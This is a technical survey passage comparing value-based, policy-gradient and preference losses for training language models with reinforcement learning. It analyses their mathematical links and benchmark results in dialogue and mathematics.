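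*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, from November 2026, studies another source of old data, the archive of responses left by a finished training run. Although the archive is fixed, it is unusually good data because it contains responses from every stage between the initial model and the final one. It therefore covers much of what the final model would write, and this coverage is what an ordinary fixed dataset is most likely to lack. Recovering a run's gains from its archive is evidence that the stored responses contain enough information to learn from, but not that only a value-based loss could extract it. Success on such an archive would also not automatically carry over to text from unrelated sources.

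## How value-based losses relate to policy gradients and direct preference methods

Several methods that nobody calls value-based minimise nearly the same quantity as TBRM and ReVal. To see the resemblance, write the regularised return of a whole response as

$$G(x,y) = R(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

By path consistency, all responses to a prompt have the same regularised return under the optimal policy, and that common number is the soft value $V(x)$. A response-level loss can therefore push the error

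$$e(x,y) = G(x,y) - V(x)$$

towards zero. Nobody can compute $V(x)$ exactly, and the methods differ mainly in how they get around this.

### Learning, estimating or cancelling the value of the prompt

*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), which learns $V(x)$ with a second network and minimises the average of $e^2$ over stored responses. Each response needs only a score, such as a user's thumbs up or down. Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and the soft value are the only solution if the data covers exactly the responses that the reference model can produce. ShiQ/tk and ReVal have the same loss, up to a constant factor, but compute the value from the logits as $\beta(v_\ell(x) - v_{\text{ref}}(x))$. TBRM uses $\beta v_\ell(x)$.

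Other methods estimate the value from several responses to the same prompt. AGRO (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) minimises the variance of $G$ within each group of responses, which in effect uses the group's average regularised return as $V(x)$. The training method for Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi k1.5 instead uses the average reward as $V(x)$ and resets the reference model to the current model at every iteration. The average reward can be far from the soft value. If half the responses are correct and β = 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the soft value is 0.93.

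Subtracting one response's error from another's removes $V(x)$ altogether. Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), from Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, fits

$$\big(G(x,y_1) - G(x,y_2)\big)^2.$$

For a group of two, AGRO's loss is the same as CoPG's apart from a constant factor, because each return differs from the average by half the difference between the two returns. CoPG accepts any numerical reward. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it with discrete ratings from a language model judge, partly because CoPG needs no critic.

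Preference methods also compare two responses but don't know their rewards. Let $\Delta$ be the log-ratio $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Richemond and colleagues write three such methods as functions of $\beta\Delta$:

- Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) minimises $(\beta\Delta - 1)^2$.
- DPO minimises $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$.
- SLiC minimises $\max(0, 1 - \beta\Delta)$.

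IPO is CoPG with the reward gap set to 1 for every pair. If the two rewards are actually 0.9 and 0.8, and β = 0.1, CoPG trains the model until the likelihood of the better response relative to the other has risen by a factor of 2.7, while IPO continues to a factor of 22,000. SLiC stops increasing this ratio at the same point as IPO but does not reduce it if it is already higher. DPO keeps increasing the ratio without limit if one response always wins, as in the three-armed bandit.

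The table compares the standard forms of these methods, with PPO and GRPO for reference.

| Method | Treatment of the prompt's value | Data needed | Networks trained | Uses the position of token rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | Second network | One scored response | Policy and value | No |
| ShiQ/tk, ReVal, TBRM | Logits at the prompt | One scored response | Policy | No |
| ShiQ | Logits at every prefix | One scored response | Policy | Yes |
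| AGRO | Group average of $G$ | Several scored responses | Policy | No |
| Kimi k1.5 | Group average of $R$ | Several scored responses from a recent model | Policy | No |
| CoPG | Cancels | Two scored responses | Policy | No |
| IPO, DPO | Cancels | Two responses and a preference | Policy | No |
| GRPO | Group average of $R$ as a baseline | Several recent scored responses | Policy | No |
| PPO | Critic at every prefix as a baseline | One recent scored response | Policy and critic | Yes |

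DRO and CoPG could train on the sum of token-level rewards, so the objection from Clavier and colleagues that they cannot use such rewards is slightly too strong. Both methods would, however, lose the position of each reward. In single-turn text, position cannot change the optimal policy because the objective depends only on the total, so knowing it could help only by making learning faster or more reliable.

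### The policy gradient inside the squared error

Hold $V(x)$ fixed and differentiate $e^2$ with respect to the policy's weights. Only the log-probability depends on them, so averaging over responses from some policy $\mu$ gives

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^2\big] = -2\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(G - V)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

If the responses are fresh, $\mu$ equals $\pi$, and the average on the right is the gradient of the KL-regularised objective $J$. A policy gradient contains the same product of return and $\nabla \ln \pi$. Here $V$ is a baseline, a number subtracted from the return to reduce noise. It has no effect on the average because

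$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A small gradient step on the squared error is a policy-gradient step with the learning rate multiplied by 2β. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel showed this link in 2017 for soft Q-learning in general. In practice, Richemond and colleagues divide the policy's gradient by β so that the step doesn't shrink when β is small.

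On old data, $V$ is no longer a mere baseline. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reference model gives each half the time, and β = 1. The soft value is 0.62, and the optimal policy is right 73% of the time. Fixing $V$ at the wrong number makes the result depend on the data:

| Share of right answers in the data | Final accuracy with V = 0 | Final accuracy with V = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
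| 10% | 54% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 73% |
| 90% | 82% | 73% |
| Fresh responses throughout | 73% | 73% |

Richemond and colleagues prove a bound that covers both columns. If $\pi_V$ is the policy that training reaches with a fixed $V$, then

$$\left|\ln\frac{\pi_V(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right| \le \frac{2}{\beta}\max_{y'}\left|\big(\bar G(x) - V(x)\big)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_V(y' \mid x)}{\mu(y' \mid x)}\right)\right|,$$

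where $\bar G(x)$ is the average regularised return of the stored responses under $\pi_V$. The right side is zero if the value is correct or if the data comes from the trained policy itself. This explains how Kimi k1.5 can use such a rough estimate of the value, since its responses come from a recent copy of the model. It also explains Richemond and colleagues' criticism of KTO, another method for single scored responses, which assumes the same constant for every prompt in a batch. An easy problem and a hard one have different values, and old data does not forgive the difference.

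Training on old data also changes the penalty. Part of the squared-error gradient comes from the squared log-ratio. This part averages to the gradient of the KL divergence on fresh data, but generally not on old data. The squared log-ratio and the KL divergence both still pull the policy towards the reference model, but with different strength for different responses.

Policy gradients have a related problem when engineers clip the importance weights that correct for old data. With exact weights, a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, but Han and Hu show that adding a constant to every reward does change it when the weights are clipped. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant, but it generally leaves a bias when each token has its own clipped weight. Han and Hu correct this by also subtracting the average of the weighted $\nabla \ln \pi$ terms. A squared-error loss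 with a learned value doesn't need these weights, but that value has to be learned well.

### One set of logits for the policy and the value

ShiQ/tk and ReVal add a complication because the same logits supply both the policy and $V$. Differentiating through both gives, on fresh responses,

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^2\big] = -2\beta\Big(\nabla J + \mathbb{E}[e]\,\nabla v_\ell(x)\Big),$$

with the sampled responses held fixed during the differentiation. The extra term moves the stored value towards the average regularised return. It vanishes once the two agree, but until then it also changes the policy, even if every logit is a separate parameter. For example, let the reference model choose between two one-token answers with probabilities of 80% and 20%, let both earn a reward of 1, and set β = 1. The policy gradient is zero, as it should be. One average step of size 0.1 on the squared error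 raises the first answer to 81.9%, because its logit appears in more of the data and so rises faster. Later steps undo the change as the value approaches 1.

The full ShiQ loss differs from a policy gradient even with all its values held fixed, because each token's gradient includes the errors from all positions up to its own. On fresh data, each of those errors contributes the same average gradient for that token, because whatever happened before the token acts as a baseline. The loss therefore gives a regularised policy gradient with each token's contribution multiplied by its position. All these contributions are zero at the optimum, so the multiplication changes the path of training but leaves the optimum the same.

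### A theoretical comparison on planning tasks

Since the losses are so closely related, does learning values produce different results from following a policy gradient? *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies this question on a task simple enough to analyse. The prompt names a start and a target in a directed graph, and the model writes a path between them, one node per token. The main experiments use a random graph of 100 nodes in which each possible edge has a 15% chance of existing. About 20% of the connected pairs are used for training and the rest for testing. A one-layer transformer first learns from ten random-walk paths for each training pair. A second graph represents Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, without natural language.

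With a reward of 1 for a valid path, 0 otherwise and no KL penalty, the policy gradient has the same loss as supervised fine-tuning on the valid paths the model has just generated. It improves on ordinary fine-tuning because the model keeps finding paths that were not in the original data. However, the model's outputs also become less varied. If two next nodes are equally good but one happens to be sampled more often in a batch, the update makes that node more likely, so it appears more often in the next batch. Wang and colleagues prove that, once the model makes no mistakes, its expected distance from an even split over valid nodes never shrinks. In the experiments, the model eventually generated only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on test pairs fell as variety disappeared. A KL penalty preserved variety but limited training accuracy.

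Their Q-learning method treats the logits as action values and trains each one towards the reward plus the highest logit at the next step. The reward design turned out to be decisive. With a reward only for a completed valid path, accuracy fell to nearly zero, because for a given target the logits of all other nodes converged to the same number. The method worked with process rewards, which add 1 for reaching the target and subtract 1 for every step along an edge that does not exist. The logit of a next node then converges to

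- 1 if the edge exists and the target is reachable from that node,
- 0 if only one of these conditions holds,
- −1 if neither does.

All good next nodes have equal logits, so the model's outputs stay varied. Training on paths from the initial model worked about as well as training on new ones. Test accuracy was also clearly higher than with the policy gradient, but some of the advantage may come from extra information, because the policy gradient learned only from the outcome reward.

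The failure with outcome rewards probably doesn't carry over to ShiQ or TBRM, because the analysis assumes that the logits depend only on the current node and the target. Under that assumption, a path that jumps along a nonexistent edge to a node from which the target is easy to reach earns no reward, but the node keeps the high value it has on valid paths. The jump therefore looks as good as a legal step. A language model's prefix still contains the illegal jump, so the value of that prefix can be zero. Backward induction over full prefixes needs no process rewards. A network whose output depends little on the earlier part of its prefix could still make this mistake, as the small transformer in these experiments did.

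The result on variety is narrower than it seems. The policy gradient in the theorem has no baseline, whereas GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero when the whole group is correct, which stops the drift at that point. Variety can still fall before the model reaches perfect accuracy. The Q-learning solution does not sample accurately at the usual temperature. If 15 of 100 next nodes have a logit of 1 and the others 0, the softmax picks a good one 32% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises this to more than 99.9%. ShiQ, TBRM and a policy gradient with the same KL penalty all have the same optimal policy, so if they end up with different amounts of variety, the difference comes from how training approaches that policy.

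### Token credit in policy gradients

Yuan and colleagues criticise policy-based methods for attributing an outcome to individual tokens in a simplistic way. But even in GRPO, which gives each response a single advantage, the update to a token also depends on the other responses in the batch. In the earlier two-token example, the rewards of AA, AB, BA and BB are 2, 0, 1 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. AA and AB share the first A, so their contributions to its update cancel. The remaining update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B at the second token, where the two responses differ.

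Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* that this happens on a large scale, even between tokens at different prefixes. They measured the probability of every token before and after single GRPO updates. For nearly half the tokens, the probability moved against the sign of the token's advantage, and successful and failed responses had similar shares of rising and falling tokens. The pattern largely disappeared when they trained only on successful responses.

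Their explanation starts from a first-order approximation. If $g_j$ is the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability, $A_j$ its advantage, $\eta$ the step size and $N$ the number of tokens in the batch, then

$$\Delta \ln \pi_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \|g_j\|^2 + \sum_{k \ne j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle\Big).$$

The sum describes the influence of all other tokens. Considering only the network's last layer, Cheng and colleagues find that two tokens influence each other substantially mainly when they are identical, they appear in similar contexts, and the model predicted both with low confidence. If the model gave the token probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$ at the two places, the influence is proportional to $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$, which is 0.25 when both probabilities are 50% and 0.0001 when both are 99%.

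To test this, they removed selected tokens from the loss. This showed that strongly coupled tokens had been raising the probability of their counterpart in 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for random tokens. They also estimated token values by generating continuations with and without a given token. Tokens that GRPO made more likely had higher values on average than those it made less likely, in both successful and failed responses. These differences are small, only thousandths in the tests that vary batch size, and they shrink or even reverse when nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail.

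The hypothesis led to two changes in how GRPO forms batches. One keeps all responses to a prompt in the same update, and the other requires a minimum share of both successes and failures. Together they raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 36.1% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Much of the 7B model's gain reflects greater stability, because its training collapsed without the changes. Balancing the batches discards some responses, which is wasteful when generation is slow.

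### Critics with more to go on

A learned critic can assign credit to tokens more directly if its predictions are accurate. In PPO, the parameter λ controls how much the advantage estimates rely on these predictions. If the only reward $R$ comes at the end and there is no discounting, λ = 1 gives token $t$ the advantage $R - V(s_t)$, while λ = 0 gives it $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the change in predicted reward caused by that token.

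Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, made λ = 0 work by giving the critic other responses to the same problem and their rewards. The average reward indicates how hard the problem is, and the responses show what the model tends to do next. They trained the critic, a Qwen3-1.7B model, on an existing collection with 32 responses per problem. To check its predictions, they took nine prefixes from each of 16 responses and generated eight continuations from each prefix. The squared error in the middle third of a response was 0.12, compared with 0.29 for a critic without the extra responses.

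The policy then learned from only 1,024 responses. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was as follows.

| Training method | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| GRPO | 19.0% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5% |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0 | 29.3% |

The better critic helped only when PPO used it for each token, which is good evidence that the gain came from assigning credit to individual tokens. The comparison with GRPO is less fair, because the critic had also been trained on the large existing collection, while GRPO used only the 1,024 responses. Manvi and colleagues computed the values once and never updated the critic, so it is uncertain how well the method works over a long run in which the policy changes a lot.

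*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the critic similar extra information but keeps λ = 1, so that errors in its predictions add noise without biasing the gradient. The critic's input may include a reference answer or the other responses in the group, but it must not include anything that depends on the token being evaluated, such as the rest of the same response. A critic given the final reward would predict it perfectly, making the advantage zero everywhere. Manvi and colleagues state the same condition and confirmed this failure experimentally.

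With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the better-informed critic beat an ordinary one in all four experiments: mixed reasoning puzzles with groups, the same mixture without groups, predicting program inputs and outputs, and Sudoku. It also beat a GRPO-style group average in the three experiments that used groups. The gain over an ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where the better-informed critic was given the completed grid and no longer had to predict whether a partial one could be solved. A larger group would not easily have matched the better-informed critic, because Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that going from 8 to 16 responses reduces the typical error of the group average from 0.19 to 0.13 at most, and even a perfect average gives a value only for the prompt.

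TETHER mixes the group average with an ordinary critic's prediction, in a proportion refitted after every batch. It outperformed the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. Compared with the group average, it did better on two tasks, equally well on one and worse on Sudoku. The experiments have two or three runs each and do not count the critic's additional computation.

The two papers disagree on how far to trust a critic. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low values of λ because of the bias, but in a side experiment they found that λ = 0.999888 worked significantly better than 1. In a response of 8,192 tokens, even this small change reduces the weight of the final reward at the first token to 40%.

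Assigning credit more finely can also make training worse. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided a reward model's score for a whole response among its sentences, its tokens or both. Dividing it among tokens alone made early training less stable, especially at high learning rates, and dividing it among sentences was safer. Using both worked best, and a language-model judge preferred the result to ordinary PPO in 53% of comparisons and preferred PPO in 36.5%. Chen and colleagues argue that human preferences concern claims and sentences, so a precise score for each token mostly adds noise. This objection applies less to ShiQ, which leaves the reward at the end of the response and learns what to expect from each prefix, although a noisy reward model will make those expectations noisy too.

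### The value-based reply

Advocates of value-based training can point out that these results all depend on recent responses. Unlike the optimal soft value, the value that a PPO critic predicts changes with the policy. The proofs that a baseline does not bias the gradient also assume that the current policy generated the data. A better critic alone would therefore not let PPO learn from a fixed dataset or from another model's logged responses. A critic that reads 31 other responses also needs a very long context, in addition to the usual memory and compute for a second network.

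The cancellation results are harder to use as evidence for either side. A response-level squared error also treats all tokens in a response alike, so opposite errors on two responses to the same prompt will cancel on their shared tokens in much the same way. If GRPO has hidden token credit, TBRM and ReVal should have it too. Yuan and colleagues' criticism of simplistic credit likewise applies to TBRM as much as to GRPO. ShiQ is different because it predicts a value at each prefix, but this helps only if the predictions are accurate enough.

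Using a single network is a disadvantage here. ShiQ stores its values in the same logits that choose the tokens, so they can depend only on what the model will see when it answers a user, which excludes the answer key and the solved Sudoku grid. DRO's separate value network could use that information. Giving it a reference answer fixed in advance for each prompt would make the soft value easier to predict without changing it, and DRO could still train on old data. None of these papers tests DRO with a value network that sees the reference answer.

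## Results on single-turn dialogue and reasoning

Most of these losses have the same optimal policy, so only experiments can show which one trains a better model. In the single-turn experiments, a reward model scores each response in dialogue and summarisation, and a program checks the final answer in mathematics.

### Dialogue scored by a reward model

Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, which contain pairs of replies to the same conversation. They trained Cohere's 7-billion-parameter R7B model for one pass through the data. DPO and CoPG used the replies in pairs, while ShiQ and a version of DRO used single replies. The researchers tried β values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each method and kept the best run. Every 50 steps, R7B answered 128 validation prompts, and a reward model trained only on the training split scored the answers.

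ShiQ and CoPG reached about the same reward at about the same KL divergence from the reference model. DPO and DRO raised the reward less. Clavier and colleagues plotted these results as curves and gave no table, so readers can see which methods did better but not by how much. Matching CoPG is a good result for ShiQ because ShiQ did not need pairs.

DRO's weak result is less informative because the version tested had no value network and instead minimised the variance of the regularised return. With one response per prompt, that variance presumably has to be computed across different prompts, so easy and hard prompts would share the same value, as in KTO.

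On UltraFeedback, a broader set of instructions with rated responses, ShiQ again matched CoPG. DPO reached a similar reward but moved much further from the reference model, as it had in the three-armed bandit, probably again because one judgment per pair doesn't show how close the decision was. The search for good settings favoured ShiQ, since Clavier and colleagues tried eleven values of β for it before narrowing them to five, but only five for CoPG and DPO. The model also scored well before training, which left little room for improvement.

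With 128 prompts, the standard error of an average score is about 9% of the standard deviation of individual scores, so small gaps between curves may be noise. Measuring success by reward also favors ShiQ and CoPG, which train on numerical rewards, over DPO.

A reward model also only approximates human preferences. Clavier and colleagues print sample replies to a user who wants to fake a voice for a cruel prank. After 100 steps of ShiQ or DPO, the model refuses but then writes the user's next messages as well as its own. A real user would find this very odd, but a reward model may not penalise it. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that the KL penalty is ShiQ's only protection against flaws in the reward model.

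### Which parts of ShiQ matter

The ablations on the Helpful and Harmless data are more informative than the comparison with other methods, because each changes one part of the loss. Without the multi-step sum, ShiQ failed to pass the final reward back through the response. Without the shaping term, it started with a much higher validation loss and ended with a worse policy. Only the higher starting loss follows from the formula. The worse final policy shows that the arbitrary level of the logits can do lasting harm in a real model, which the bandit experiment could not test.

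ShiQ/tk, the response-level version, did as well as the full loss. Including the errors at individual tokens therefore gave no measurable benefit in this setting, where the only reward comes at the end of the response.

The results differ for GN-IVO, which compares unfinished responses within a newly generated group. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts, using public reward models to score responses. Online DPO, one of their baselines, generates two responses and treats the one with the higher reward as preferred. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

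| Method | Helpfulness, 1.5B | Helpfulness, 3B | Summaries, 1.5B | Summaries, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GN-IVO | 1.65 | 3.37 | 2.42 | 3.35 |
| GN-IVO, whole responses only | 1.45 | 2.56 | 2.15 | 3.40 |
| GRPO | 1.59 | 2.01 | 1.15 | 2.34 |
| RLOO | 1.12 | 1.53 | 2.47 | 3.18 |
| Online DPO | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 2.91 |
| DRO | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.83 | 3.10 |
| OREO | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 2.72 |
| PPO | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 2.81 |

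GN-IVO is first or close to first in every column, and its lead on helpfulness with the larger model is big enough to take seriously. The smaller differences are less reliable because each number is the best of three training runs, chosen by test-set score. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which favours methods whose scores vary more between runs. GRPO and RLOO are closely related, yet GRPO scores much higher than RLOO on helpfulness and much lower on summaries, so tuning probably matters a lot. GN-IVO, GRPO and RLOO also generated a group of responses for each prompt, while PPO, DRO and OREO generated one.

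### Mathematics from stored answers

DQO and OREO, which train a value network alongside the policy, have the most direct tests on fixed datasets. For DQO, Ji and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each training problem from the model they were about to train and labelled them right or wrong. They did this with Gemma 1.1 7B and with a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B first trained on 4,096 long solutions from a larger reasoning model. Wang and colleagues, who introduced OREO, ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B. Both studies included rejection sampling, which is ordinary next-token training on only the correct answers, as a baseline.

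The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's school problems, followed by accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Method | Qwen 7B (DQO study) | Gemma 7B (DQO study) | Qwen 1.5B (OREO study) | DeepSeekMath 7B (OREO study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.6 / 58.6 | 39.7 / 17.0 | 73.5 / 47.5 | 82.9 / 46.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 82.0 / 71.4 | 53.6 / 21.7 | 74.9 / 50.3 | 83.6 / 47.2 |
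| DPO | 82.0 / 68.2 | 63.5 / 23.2 | 74.4 / 49.2 | 82.4 / 47.2 |
| KTO | 78.6 / 61.3 | 50.5 / 18.6 | 73.4 / 48.3 | 82.5 / 46.9 |
| DRO | 79.9 / 66.9 | 62.9 / 24.6 | – | – |
| DQO or OREO | 83.0 / 74.2 | 64.5 / 24.9 | 77.3 / 52.5 | 85.9 / 49.2 |

DQO, the value-based method, scored highest in all eight comparisons, beating the runner-up by 0.3 to 2.8 points. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, DQO reached 25.3%, rejection sampling 23.1% and DPO 17.4%. The small gap between DQO and rejection sampling slightly weakens the argument that failed answers are valuable, since rejection sampling discards them all. With the Qwen models, rejection sampling did at least as well as DPO, which uses failed answers. With Gemma, however, it scored about 10 points below DPO and 11 below DQO on GSM8K.

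Ji and colleagues also sampled answers with five random seeds. On GSM8K, Qwen 7B scored 81.95% (standard deviation 0.66) with DQO and 81.09% (standard deviation 0.51) with rejection sampling. The standard deviations measure the noise in generating answers from one trained model, and a second training run could differ by more.

Adding rewards within the response raised DQO's accuracy on Gemma only slightly further, by 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH. To compute these rewards, Ji and colleagues cut each stored answer into segments, generated 20 continuations from the end of each segment, and gave the prefix a positive score if at least one continuation was correct. A prefix can get a positive score even if 19 of its 20 continuations are wrong, so the scores may have been too lenient to add much.

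In Wang and colleagues' experiments, OREO kept improving over three rounds of generating answers and training on them, while rejection sampling levelled off. After training, they used OREO's value network to guide a search that kept the seven most promising unfinished solutions. This raised accuracy by 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on MATH, relative to choosing the likeliest token each time. The search takes a lot of computation because it generates 49 candidates for every step of the solution.

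Q♯ was compared with a narrower set of methods. Zhou and colleagues report that it achieves higher accuracy and lower KL divergence than controlled decoding and VAS, two methods that steer by the reference model's average reward. These results support using Q♯ to steer a frozen model, but they do not show how it compares with training the model itself.

### Whether token-level errors help

OREO's ablation contradicts ShiQ's. When Wang and colleagues replaced the policy's token-level loss with a single error for the whole response, math accuracy fell. Treating each reasoning step as an action worked about as well as treating each token as an action, and slightly better on GSM8K.

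One explanation is that the two methods store their values differently. ShiQ can satisfy its extra equations by shifting the level of its logits, whereas OREO has a separate value network that can learn from many problems to recognize mistakes. The tasks also differ. One wrong step can ruin a mathematical solution, but the quality of a chat reply usually depends on the whole text.

Wang and colleagues use a solution with a wrong addition step to illustrate the advantage of a separate value network. The network's estimate falls from 0.816 to 0.385 at the mistake, while the value implied by the policy's log-ratios changes much less. In a harder example, only the value network gives the correct step the higher value. Both examples were selected, so they do not test the explanation.

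The KL penalty may also confound the ablation. Both versions of OREO add the same form of penalty, but the token-level loss is an average over the response, while the response-level loss is a single squared term that isn't divided by the response's length. Unless Wang and colleagues retuned the penalty's coefficient, the penalty was much weaker relative to the main loss in the response-level version.

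The token-level loss alone does not explain DQO's lead over DRO. Ji and colleagues show that DRO is the special case of DQO in which the whole response is one action, but DQO also uses importance weights, which DRO as originally defined does not have. Without the weights in the policy loss, DQO scored at most 58.7% on GSM8K with Gemma, below DRO's 62.9%.

Choi and colleagues found the reverse when they ran both OREO and DRO as baselines for GN-IVO. DRO outperformed OREO in all four columns of the dialogue and summary table, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning an accurate value at every position. Their models generated one new response per prompt, whereas DQO's value network had 20 stored answers to each problem. These results suggest that token-level losses help when the values are accurate but can hurt otherwise.

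### Mathematics with newly generated answers

Researchers have mostly compared TBRM and ReVal, whose losses square one error per response, with policy-gradient methods that generate fresh responses. Yuan and colleagues tested TBRM on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The table shows their average scores across these six benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
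|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

With the same number of responses, TBRM leads by about one point. Every method improves the 7B model by at least 16 points, so the choice of method accounts for only a small part of the gain.

TBRM's savings over PPO are clearer. With one response per prompt, TBRM needed a third less GPU memory and 22.5% less time per step than PPO, mainly because it has no critic to store and train. GRPO has no critic either, and it and TBRM needed about the same resources when each generated four responses per prompt. Yuan and colleagues also report that TBRM with one response was 3.1 times as fast per step as GRPO with four, though its accuracy was about one point lower. The speed-up comes mostly from generating fewer responses.

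Checking the final answer is more reliable than using a reward model's score, but it can still give credit for faulty work. In one AIME problem that Yuan and colleagues print, 2,024 finite sets of positive integers have their largest element in an unknown set $A$, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of $A$. For each $a$ in $A$, there are $2^{a-1}$ sets with largest element $a$. The trained model counts one too few for each $a$, which leaves an extra term in its equation. It then ignores that term, which cancels the first mistake and gives the correct answer, 55. A program that checks only the final answer would give this solution full marks.

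For ReVal, Wang and colleagues used the same six sets plus GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning.

| Method | R1-Distill-1.5B, all seven | R1-Distill-1.5B, without GPQA | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all seven | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.7 | 37.9 | 25.7 | 27.8 |
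| TBRM | 42.3 | 44.8 | 36.9 | 39.8 |
| GRPO | 43.4 | 45.9 | 38.4 | 41.4 |
| ReVal | 45.6 | 47.7 | 39.6 | 42.1 |

About half of ReVal's lead over GRPO on the 7B model comes from GPQA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better generalisation, since the training problems were all mathematical, but the 7B model's gain may largely reflect better formatting. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet the starting models scored only 15.8% and 12.8%. Many of their responses probably ended without an answer in the required format. ReVal raised the 7B model to 24.8%, which is still no better than guessing.

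ReVal also had some advantages in the set-up. It made two updates per round of generation, while Wang and colleagues say the on-policy methods used each batch once. For the 7B model, they also added centred rewards and periodic resets of the reference model. They compared these options on the same seven benchmarks as in the final table, which tends to make the chosen version look slightly better than it is.

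With one response per prompt, ReVal beat GRPO on the 1.5B model by 4.8 points on AIME and 4.6 on GPQA. Reusing old responses should help most in this setting, and GRPO is badly suited to it because there is no group of responses to compare.

GN-IVO's results in mathematics look stronger, but its lead over GRPO comes mostly from a few problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 35.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 32.4% for GRPO and 30.3% for OREO. Choi and colleagues generated only one answer per problem, and three of the benchmarks are small, with 40 problems in AMC and 30 in each of the two AIME sets. GN-IVO solved four more of these 100 problems than GRPO did, which accounts for more than 80% of its lead over GRPO.

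### Why TBRM beats GRPO in one study and loses in another

TBRM beats GRPO in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues but loses to it in those of Wang and colleagues. On the six benchmarks the studies share, it is 1.3 points ahead in the first study and 1.6 behind in the second. Both studies trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference, but their training conditions differed in many ways.

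| Setting | TBRM study | ReVal study |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DAPO's collection | DeepScaleR |
| Responses per prompt | 1 or 4 | 8 |
| Maximum response length | 2,048 tokens | About 8,000 tokens |
| Training steps | 760 | 650 |
| Learning rate for TBRM | 2 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| β for TBRM | 0.002 | Not reported |
| KL penalty in GRPO | 0.001 | None |

The learning rate is a plausible cause. Yuan and colleagues chose a rate for TBRM and mostly used recommended settings for PPO and GRPO. Wang and colleagues used a rate recommended for policy gradients, which was less than half the rate Yuan and colleagues used for TBRM with four responses. Wang and colleagues also didn't report β for TBRM, which could matter too. If they used 0.02, as they did for ReVal on this model, the arbitrary starting level of the logits would have disturbed training ten times as much, relative to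 the reward, as it would at 0.002.

The second study also used a newer version of GRPO, which allowed larger increases than decreases in a token's probability and corrected for differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. Sampling eight responses per prompt instead of four also helps GRPO directly, because it reduces the error in the group's average reward. If the model solves a problem half the time, the typical error falls from 0.25 to 0.18. TBRM learns from the extra responses too but doesn't use a group average. The maximum response length probably mattered less for this model, since its responses averaged about 600 tokens.

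Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 10.6% on AIME 2024 in the TBRM study, 19.0% in the ReVal study, and 23.0% in the study by Choi and colleagues. Prompts and sampling methods can evidently change a score by more than the choice between two training methods does, so scores from different papers are not comparable. Even within a paper, some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format.

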